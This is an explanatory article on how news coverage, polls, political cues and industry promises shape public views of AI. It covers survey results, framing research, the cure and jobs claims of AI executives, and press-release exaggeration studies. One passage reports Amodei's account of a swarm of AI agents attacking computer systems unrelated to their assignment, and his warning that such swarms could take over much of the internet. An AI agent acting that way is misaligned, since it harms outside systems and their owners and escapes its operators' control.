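# How media, politicians and industry shape public attitudes toward AI and other new technologies

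## How people form opinions about technologies they hardly know

People often form attitudes toward a new technology, meaning overall leanings for or against it, before they have used it and long before they could explain how it works. Political scientists, psychologists and communication researchers have studied where these attitudes come from, first for nuclear power and genetically modified food and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI), the computer systems that write text, recognise images and do other work that once required a person. Competing explanations trace the attitudes either to what newspapers, politicians and companies tell the public or to the public's own experience, material interests and distrust of institutions.

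Knowledge of AI is widespread but shallow. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Of these, 96% said they knew at least a little about AI, and about half said they had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. Yet about half never used a chatbot, a program that answers questions in conversation. Asked which technology came to mind first, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Many Americans therefore base their view of AI largely on hearsay, and they do not all picture the same thing.

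### From promise to attitude

Suppose a state governor announces that public hospitals will use AI to read chest scans and that patients will get results in hours instead of weeks. This is a promise, a public claim that a technology will bring a stated benefit. The governor belongs to the elite, which in this field means anyone whose public statements reach many people and carry weight, including company heads, leading scientists and prominent commentators.

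A newspaper reporter covering the announcement can build the story around earlier treatment, or around radiologists' jobs and the privacy of patients' records, without changing any facts. The two versions differ in their frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises some considerations over others. Here the frames are AI as progress and AI as danger. If this difference in emphasis makes readers of one version more favourable to AI than readers of the other, researchers call the result a framing effect.

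Some residents never see the story, and some who do soon forget it. Others remember it but think the governor is exaggerating, which is why researchers separate reception (taking a message in) from acceptance (believing it). Even a reader who believes the promise forms her attitude by weighing it against other concerns. She may welcome quicker results but worry about her brother's job, because he reads scans for a living.

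Her neighbour skips most of this. He knows nothing about image recognition, but he voted for the governor, so he takes the governor's side. He is using an elite cue, a signal of where a known person or party stands, as a shortcut to his own view. The same cue can push the governor's opponents the other way, and neither response requires an argument about AI. Frames and cues usually appear in the same news story, so researchers have to design studies specifically to separate their effects.

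A promise can get lost at every step. Suppose half the state hears it, half of those people remember it and half of those believe it. Only one resident in eight then has it in mind when weighing the matter. These fractions are invented, but they show how a prominent campaign could have little effect. People also don't always follow these steps in order. They can forget a story and keep the unease it gave them. Someone who already dislikes AI may disbelieve the promise for that reason, so attitudes shape beliefs too. And a patient who gets a wrong result from the new software can form an opinion without any news coverage.

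Agenda-setting concerns whether people think about AI at all and how much it seems to matter beside other issues, while framing concerns the considerations they bring to it once they do. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea of agenda-setting in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and compared the issues these voters called most important with those their news sources covered most. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. However, this was a correlation in one town, and editors may have been following their readers' concerns.

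Voters can dislike AI without considering it the country's most important issue. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April, and 54% had an unfavourable opinion of AI technology. When asked to name the most important issue facing the country in their own words, 26% said prices, the most common answer. AI does not appear among the published categories, though a few of the 17% who said the economy or jobs may have had it in mind. Pollsters also shape the agenda through the answers they offer. NBC News (2026) gave voters a list of nine issues in its February–March poll, and AI was not on it.

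### What Americans currently say about AI

The Pew Research Center (2026), a US survey institute, has asked adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, in results that it published in August, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. In 2021 the concerned share was 37%. Nearly all of the rise fell between December 2022, when the figure was 38%, and the summer of 2023, when it reached 52%. It has barely moved since. (The 2021 question opened with a short description of AI programs, which later versions dropped. As the next reading differed by only one point, the change probably mattered little.)

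Those months followed the public release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a common topic of conversation. The timing does not help us choose between the rival explanations, because the launch brought extensive news coverage and a first chance to try the chatbot at the same time.

The overall share of people concerned about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that the concerned share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A single national message that moves everyone in the same direction can't easily explain these changes.

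The trend looks different when the question changes. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults said that AI does more harm than good, 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% saw equal amounts of each. The harm figure was 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025, so the public appears to be turning against AI if the series starts in 2025 but not if it starts in 2023. Gallup and the Pew Research Center agree that young adults have become more negative. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the share answering "more harm" rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

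Views were even more negative in the most recent poll, which ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos conducted in October 2026. Of 2,545 adults, 57% said AI is bad for society, according to WGY's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). That share was 63% among Democrats, while 51% of Republicans called AI beneficial.

### The question is also a message

Like a news story, but on a smaller scale, a survey question brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out. It also limits which answers people can give. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 44% said harm, 38% said good and 18% offered no opinion. In Gallup's survey, which asked about society in general and let people choose "equal amounts", only 9% said good. Much of the apparent enthusiasm disappears when people can choose a middle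 answer.

In October 2025, the research newsletter Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Among people who had thought only of effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, including jobs and privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The survey can't establish that, because nobody assigned respondents to think about society. Those who did may have thought of jobs and privacy because they already disliked AI.

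The two 2026 polls that differ most both surveyed registered voters. In March, an NBC News poll found that 26% were positive about AI. In July, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported a HarrisX poll in which 56% were favourable. Opinion almost certainly did not shift by 30 points in four months, and the Fox News poll, which falls between the two, helps explain the difference.

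| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Registered voters | What people rated | Neutral option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | 1,000, mostly by mobile phone or texted link | "Feelings", on a five-point scale | Yes (27% chose it) | 26% | 46% |
| Fox News | 17–20 April | 1,001, a random draw from a national voter file | Favourable or unfavourable opinion | No | 43% | 54% |
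| HarrisX, in Barrab | July | 2,011, recruitment not stated | Favourable or unfavourable view, exact wording not stated | Not stated | 56% | 36% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the NBC News figures have a margin of error of about three points. A real swing toward AI is also unlikely, since neither the Pew Research Center nor Gallup found one in 2026.

The neutral option explains much of the difference between the NBC News and Fox News polls. Both reached voters in much the same way and had them rate AI in a list with Donald Trump, the immigration agency ICE and the political parties, but Fox News offered no neutral answer. Its favourable share was 17 points higher than NBC's and its unfavourable share 8 points higher. This is roughly what would happen if most of the neutral voters had to pick a side and about two in three of those chose "favourable". The estimate is rough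 because the polls were seven weeks apart and NBC asked about "feelings" while Fox asked for an "opinion".

The neutral option cannot explain the whole difference between the two polls. If every neutral voter in the NBC News poll had been positive, the total would have been 53%, still below the other poll's 56%. The negative answers are harder to explain. A neutral option draws people away from both sides, so the NBC News poll, the only one of the two known to have one, should show less hostility, but its negative share is ten points higher. In The Harris Poll's *Curious Energy Meets Protective Instincts*, 48% were positive about AI even though 25% chose a neutral answer.

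The samples may explain part of the remaining difference. For a different July survey, The Harris Poll and HarrisX (2026) recruited voters through opt-in web panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. If HarrisX did the same for its AI poll, it may have reached more people who are at ease with technology. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that people who used AI more had a less negative outlook on it, regardless of how much they had heard about it. Question order may also have played a part. HarrisX asked voters to respond to statements that AI could cut time spent on repetitive tasks and that it marks a new industrial revolution, and more than 70% agreed with each. If those statements came before the overall rating, they would have framed AI positively, but Barrab does not give the order.

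So the two figures do not measure a change, and neither shows how many voters really like AI. Nor are the 74% outside the 26% all opposed. The comparison does suggest that perhaps a quarter of voters have such weak leanings that their answers depend on the options offered. Results also vary with the question within a single poll. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% in the NBC poll thought AI's costs outweigh its benefits, eleven points more than had negative feelings about it. The newspaper also described "positive" feelings as "favorable views", which made the 26% look directly comparable with polls that had asked a different question.

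### What a poll, a panel and a survey experiment can establish

A poll measures a population's opinions at one moment, provided that the sample resembles the population. Repeating it with the same wording shows whether the total has changed, but not which people changed their minds or why. Support could stay at 52% because nobody changed their mind, or because equal numbers switched in each direction. Chatbot users may like AI because they use it, or they may have started using it because they already liked it.

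A panel study surveys the same people more than once, so it can show the order in which things happened. (Pollsters also use "panel" for any standing pool of respondents, as in "web panel" above.) Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a panel study, with 1,330 US adults in February–March 2026 and 1,320 in June–July. People who used AI more in the first wave were no less likely to oppose local data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, in the second. This counts against the idea that familiarity with AI reduces such opposition. But a panel study cannot rule out a hidden third cause. If people who read hopeful news in March like AI better in June, an optimistic temperament might explain both.

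A survey experiment deals with this by randomly giving half of a sample a text about quicker diagnoses and the other half one about lost jobs, then asking everybody the same question. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, party, occupation and temperament, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the texts. A pollster could also resolve much of the puzzle over the two voter polls this way, by giving a random half of one sample the five-point scale and the other half a simple choice between favourable and unfavourable.

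Participants in framing experiments read a text that many of them would otherwise have scrolled past, and they usually answer questions minutes later, before they have had time to forget it or hear the other side. These experiments can therefore show that a frame can change opinions, but they may overstate how much it does so in ordinary life.

Research on AI attitudes relies heavily on surveys, which provide weaker evidence than experiments about whether messages change opinions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news coverage. The review defines opinions as judgments "typically shaped by prevailing media and political narratives". This definition assumes that messages shape opinion, but most of the surveys could not test whether they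 do, or by how much.

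## What industry and politicians promise, and why they promise it

A small number of company heads and politicians have made many of the best-known promises about AI, and several of them have also given grave warnings about it. Most of the promises are about medicine, cheaper goods or national strength. They have appeared in essays, speeches and share offerings and, in 2026, in advertising campaigns.

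### Cures and longer lives

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed medical promise. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could go right if companies built "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies at once. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He guessed that biology would then make 50 to 100 years' worth of human researchers' progress in five to ten years.

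Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, and they could often have made them years earlier. He infers that a shortage of talent holds biology back and that a vast supply of artificial talent could speed up discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that a hundredfold speedup is possible, because cells, animals and patients take time to respond. The advances he expects include prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, a human lifespan of about 150 years, and possibly a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths.

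Amodei's figure of a 95% fall in cancer deaths is higher than his own reasoning supports. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace they would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. So even a century of progress in a decade would fall short, unless progress was going to speed up anyway. Amodei admitted that he had used no rigorous method and that the list would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

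On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres. He appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Altman said that diseases "will be cured at an unprecedented rate", The Daily Beast reported, but he gave no date or number. Scripps News quoted Ellison on a cancer vaccine and on a blood test in which AI would identify the cancers that seriously threaten a patient.

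The companies committed $100 billion at once and up to $500 billion over four years, according to RTÉ. Trump said the project would create more than 100,000 jobs, and a White House post quoted by TelecomTalk said they would come "almost immediately". At the full $500 billion, that is about $5 million per job, which suggests most of the money was meant for buildings and computer chips.

Each side had something to gain from the event. PBS noted that the project went back to 2024 and that construction had already started, yet all three businessmen credited Trump with making it possible. This let Trump claim credit for a huge investment in his first days in office. In return, the companies got his public backing and, Fortune (2025) reported, the prospect of executive orders to help new data centres.

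### Cheap goods and national strength

Altman has promised lower prices since at least 2021. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay published that year, he asked readers to imagine housing, food, education and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $300,000 house would cost about $300 after 20 years. He was more careful in *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he wrote that many goods would eventually become much cheaper but that land and luxury goods might become more expensive. Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described intelligence "too cheap to meter" as within reach, reviving a slogan from the early years of nuclear power.

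The reasoning behind these promises is that wages make up much of the cost of most goods, so prices should fall once machines do the work. Customers benefit only if companies face enough competition to pass on their savings. Workers who lose their wages also need some other income. A promise of very cheap goods and a warning of mass unemployment can therefore describe the effects of the same change on customers and on workers.

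Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. At a US–Saudi investment forum in November 2025, he predicted that AI and robots would provide whatever people wanted, making work optional within 10 to 20 years and eventually making money unimportant. Tesla is developing humanoid robots, so Musk was also describing the market for one of his own products.

Politicians more often promise national strength. In an executive order of 23 January 2025, Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". That July his administration published *Winning the Race*, an action plan that compared the contest to the space race and treated China as the main rival. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at the Stargate event Trump spoke of "great competition for AI" and said of the technology, "We want it to be in this country". A promise to win this race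 is hard to test because nobody has defined what winning means. It also gives listeners who expect no personal benefit from AI a reason to accept its drawbacks and reject restrictions, because the alternative they are presented with is that another country wins.

### Warnings from the same people

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also imagined a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, and a fifth of people have no work.

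Dario Amodei broadened the warning in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether it had the maturity to use it (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

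That September, Amodei (2026) combined both messages in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He began by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Three paragraphs later, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan would start with independent inspectors working inside AI companies and move on to agreed limits, first among democratic countries and then worldwide.

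Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies were joining the call. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Both had backed similar warnings in 2023. Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he also launched his own AI company, xAI.

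The promised cures and the warnings are consistent, because both rest on the belief that AI will become extremely powerful. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the risks were the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, which makes the promised cures a reason to take the warnings seriously. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build AI. If so, it matters a great deal which company leads, and Amodei runs a company that presents itself as the careful one.

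Trump rejected the warnings two days after Amodei's September essay. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote on Truth Social, mocking the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and himself as a sufficient safeguard. Yet in a television interview in February 2024, before he returned to office, Trump had called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing there is. People who take their cue from him have therefore heard conflicting views, and those who remember Altman at his side in January 2025 have since seen the two men disagree.

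Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated, Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. They may be afraid of what they are building. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so even a frightened executive would prefer a rule that binds everyone. Self-interest could also lead them to ask for regulation, because a general slowdown hurts the leading company least. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

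### From promise to obligation

Sociologists have studied technological promises since the 1990s, mostly without asking whether the people who make them are honest. Harro van Lente set out the main ideas in *Promising Technology* (1993). Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente surveyed the field in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They argue that expectations help create the future they describe, because people spend money, choose careers and write laws because of them before the technology exists.

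The process starts when somebody makes a claim large enough to justify an investment. Funders usually can't check the claim, but ignoring it is risky because a competitor who backs it and turns out to be right will leave them behind. Even doubters may therefore invest. Once they have, managers draw up budgets and targets, and other organisations make plans that depend on the results. The possibility becomes a requirement with a deadline, a change that van Lente calls the promise–requirement cycle. Outsiders later compare the results with the original claim. A technology that has made real progress can look like a failure by that standard, and its supporters may make a new promise to keep the money coming.

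Some promises come true partly because of this process. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers planned their products around the prediction, each expecting its rivals to keep up, and their spending helped make it come true. Medicine responds less readily to this kind of pressure, because more money can pay for more trials but can't shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years to see who survives.

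Amodei's promise about cancer has now gone through most of these steps. In January 2025, as Gizmodo reported, he repeated the prediction of a century's progress in five or ten years, calling it a guess. By November 2026 it was part of the case for buying shares in Anthropic. Ahead of the company's first public share sale, its seven founders wrote to investors that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach", naming cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease among others. In a video for the same investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade, according to Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*

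The sale raised $81.3 billion, as reported in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Nobody can say how much of that the cancer promise brought in, because investors were also buying a company with fast-growing sales and, as Karpf mentions, a claim to a potential market of $30 trillion. The promise may have done more to attract allies. The founders' letter describes work with pharmaceutical companies on everything from drug discovery to clinical trials.

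Anthropic has also taken on obligations that only make sense if AI keeps improving and selling. It has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document that the company had to publish before selling shares. Unlike the medical promise, these commitments are binding, so Anthropic will owe the money even if AI fails to cure cancer.

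People were already judging the industry against its promises before the share sale. In August 2026 Amodei himself said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they "haven't yet delivered" on those promises. He wrote that saying AI would cure cancer had become a cliché, that most people thought it deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" was what would work. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies produce advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

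Three months later Amodei repeated the promise in the video, in a stronger form. His deadline had hardly changed. In 2024 he had written of achieving everything on his list in 7 to 12 years, which meant between 2031 and 2036, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But in 2024 he had expected some rare cancers to persist and had promised only "improved treatment" for heart disease, and the video had neither exception. It also dropped the condition that the years count only from the arrival of powerful AI, which would have let him explain a delay. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the ten-year timetable impossible, and several doctors objected too.

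### Telling a forecast from a sales pitch

Amodei may still believe everything he says. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he has survived cancer. In 2024 he said he usually avoided talking about AI's benefits because company heads who do so can sound like propagandists. Predicting mass unemployment also seems unlikely to help sell a product.

It may be less odd than it looks, since many employers would pay for a machine that could replace half of all junior office workers. The contrast between Anthropic's warnings to investors and Amodei's blunter essays is more revealing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the law requires companies that sell shares to disclose what could go wrong, and Mowshowitz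 found that the filing mentioned extinction only briefly and played down the danger. Anthropic has made some sacrifice, however. Mowshowitz concluded in October that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Outsiders can't observe whether people who make promises about AI are sincere, and neither sincerity nor having shares to sell determines whether a forecast is right. Critics have commitments too. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who argues that the promise of superintelligence curing cancer doesn't hold up under scrutiny, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. The Center for Humane Technology, which interviewed her, notes that she still expects AI to revolutionise medicine if people build it the right way.

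Outsiders can check whether a speaker's claim could be proved wrong. A forecaster says what will happen and by when, in terms others could measure, and admits how unsure she is.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Measurable outcome | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Most cancer eliminated | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | "Could very easily be wrong" |
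| Altman, January 2025 | Diseases cured at an unprecedented rate | None | None | None |
| White House, January 2025 | 100,000 jobs from Stargate | "Almost immediately" | Number of jobs | None |
| Altman, February 2025 | Many goods much cheaper | "Eventually" | None | Land and luxury goods may cost more |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone | 1–5 years | Unemployment of 10–20% | "Could" |
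| Musk, November 2025 | Work becomes optional | 10–20 years | None | Presented as a prediction |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer and three other conditions "relics of the past" | Less than a decade | Not defined, but failure would be obvious | "I think" |

Amodei's 2024 essay comes closest to a forecast, although its deadline depends on an event whose date people could dispute. Altman's White House remark is the least like a forecast, since no future medical statistics could contradict it. The jobs promise has a number and a deadline, but it would be hard to judge without a rule for counting temporary construction workers.

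None of these speakers gave a probability. Hedging with "could" or "I think" is honest, but it also lets speakers claim credit if the cure arrives and point to the hedge if it doesn't. It would be easier to hold someone to a forecast that US cancer deaths have a 70% chance of halving by 2036, especially if they made many forecasts at 70% and we could check whether about seven in ten came true. Warnings need probabilities too. Amodei said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, he may have been wrong, or companies may have heeded him and prevented it.

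## How newsrooms pass on, soften or reverse the message

Few people read a company's letter to investors or a 20,000-word essay by its chief executive. Most hear of a promise through a news story that several people have shaped. When the governor in the earlier example announces that AI will read chest scans, the governor's office sends newsrooms a press release, an account with quotations that reporters can copy. A reporter decides whom else to call. An editor decides whether the story runs on the front page, in the business section or not at all. A sub-editor usually writes the headline. Any of them can strengthen the promise, weaken it or turn it into a warning.

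### From press release to headline

The best evidence on press releases comes from health research, where anyone can check a release against the published study. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. Coders looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect where the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from work on animals or cells. For example, they recorded an exaggeration if a paper reported that wine drinking was associated with cancer and the release said that wine increases the risk of cancer.

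| Type of exaggeration | Releases with it | Stories with it, if the release had it | Stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but these figures imply that about seven in ten stories with overstated causal claims followed a release that had already overstated them. Scientists approve most university releases, so they share the responsibility. But the study can't prove that the releases misled reporters, because a press officer and a reporter might independently overstate the same tempting result.

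Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage. Of the releases with overstated causal claims, 57% led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others. Chance could explain that gap, but the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of 20 percentage points. But a Dutch study of 129 releases found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

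Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), who report the Dutch result, repeated the British study with releases from 2014 and 2015. Overstated causal claims appeared in 82% of stories when the release contained them and in 16% when it did not, close to the original result. Stories also tended to exaggerate animal research when the releases did, but exaggerated advice did not follow this pattern. The researchers suspect that their coding rule explains the exception. It required coders to record exaggerated advice when a release gave advice and the research paper gave none, even if the advice was a warning against eating too much chocolate in a release about its benefits.

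In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing press releases changes the news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health releases before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which would receive suggested edits. Some edits matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, some added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, and some did both. The remaining releases received only a harmless synonym. Coders who did not know which edits each release had received then examined 2,257 news items.

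Headlines fitted the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the press release's claims, and in 52% when they had not. The corrections did not reduce coverage, since 55% of releases made the news in each group. The effect is small, but press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested corrections, and many releases in the comparison group were already accurate. Sorting the releases by whether their final claims fitted the evidence gives a much larger gap, 60% against 32%. That comparison is not randomised, however, and offices that write careful releases may differ in other ways. A fully corrected release probably improves headlines by more than four points, but the trial did not measure how much more.

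Press offices may also have learned from the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports fewer overstated causal claims after the earlier research appeared.

Researchers can't easily repeat this work for AI companies, because many product announcements have no published study behind them. Universities do publish studies about AI, but their press releases can also overstate the findings. In February 2026 the Corvinus University of Budapest published a release headed *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology itself*. According to the release, new research shows that optimistic or pessimistic coverage strongly influences expectations of AI. The researchers analysed the content of 208 newspaper articles and did not measure readers' expectations.

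### AI coverage before ChatGPT

British news coverage of AI in 2018 depended heavily on companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) covers eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives (Oxford Martin School, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 2018). Industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, made up a third of all sources, nearly twice as many as academic sources and six times as many as government ones. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles. Reporters often presented AI as the answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and rarely asked whether something else might work better.

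Journalists who quoted a professor did not always get an independent view. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, counted news mentions of the 150 most cited academic experts on AI in Britain and the United States. The 16% with industry affiliations received 65% of the mentions.

American newspapers also relied on business sources but gave risks almost as much attention as benefits. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, analysed 399 articles that five newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. Almost 65% cited someone from business and 29% cited a scientist. Benefits appeared in 53% of articles and risks in 48%. Articles described misuse, job losses and invasions of privacy more concretely than any benefit, but were vague about threats to human existence. The balance varied greatly by topic. Among the 143 articles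 mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. The overall balance could therefore change as reporters took up other topics, even if no reporter became more hostile. Ethics, for example, featured in 8% of articles in 2017 and 27% in 2018.

Coverage became more critical over the following years. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to identify the main frames in 3,098 articles from the previous decade, published in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They also searched for references to surveillance, biased data, cybercrime and false information, and found a growing emphasis on problems. These outlets may not represent the press as a whole. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied both tabloids and quality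 newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that articles from November 2020 to November 2022 still focused mainly on progress and economic benefits, and that speakers from business and science were the most prominent.

The study behind the Corvinus release, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), covers part of the same period. It examined articles about AI in three leading American newspapers from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of articles and the reverse was true in 37%, but the balance varied widely with the newspaper and the people it quoted.

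| Articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting people with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Benefits led costs overall only because of *The Wall Street Journal*, a business newspaper that supplied almost half of the articles. In the other two newspapers combined, costs led benefits by about 46% to 34%.

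People with a stake include company staff and university researchers describing their own inventions. The choice of source may not have caused the gap between 71% and 12%. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the maker, and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics, so the subject could determine both the source and the tone. Journalists could also criticize a technology without quoting a critic. Costs still dominated in 38% of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake, because the reporters voiced their own objections, compared with 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*.

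Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints about broken ones, but complaints were more common than promises. The promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from people developing the product. Some journalists cited old promises as evidence against the companies. *The New York Times* called IBM's AI system Watson "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype". Others welcomed slow progress because it left people's jobs intact. The most common criticism, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned fears of mass job losses.

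### AI coverage since ChatGPT

The number of articles rose steeply in 2023, when public concern also grew. Vicsek and colleagues note that because there are so many articles, most researchers analyse only headlines or parts of the text. Some of these studies found that coverage emphasised risks more than before, while another found that it was still mostly positive. The data-centre dispute of 2026 offers some evidence on whether coverage affects opinion outside experiments.

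Between June 2020 and September 2023, journalists began to treat AI as a much more powerful technology, according to a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The study covered *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also tended to present AI as inevitable, though with consequences still undecided. Magalhães argues that this serves large technology companies even when the reporting is critical. Readers who think they can't stop AI have less reason to ask whether it should be introduced.

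Company voices remained prominent. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. People from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned. The newspaper called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", which implies that real expertise lies inside the companies. Barakat does not state how many articles she analysed, and one newspaper over three months is a narrow base for conclusions about the press.

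*Artificial Intelligence in 2024* identifies disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms, environmental costs and threats to human existence as the main fears in established US media. It concludes that coverage had moved past its early optimism but still encouraged investment and adoption. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* gave the most attention to social and economic effects, and that their journalists more often assigned responsibility for ethical problems to society than to individuals.

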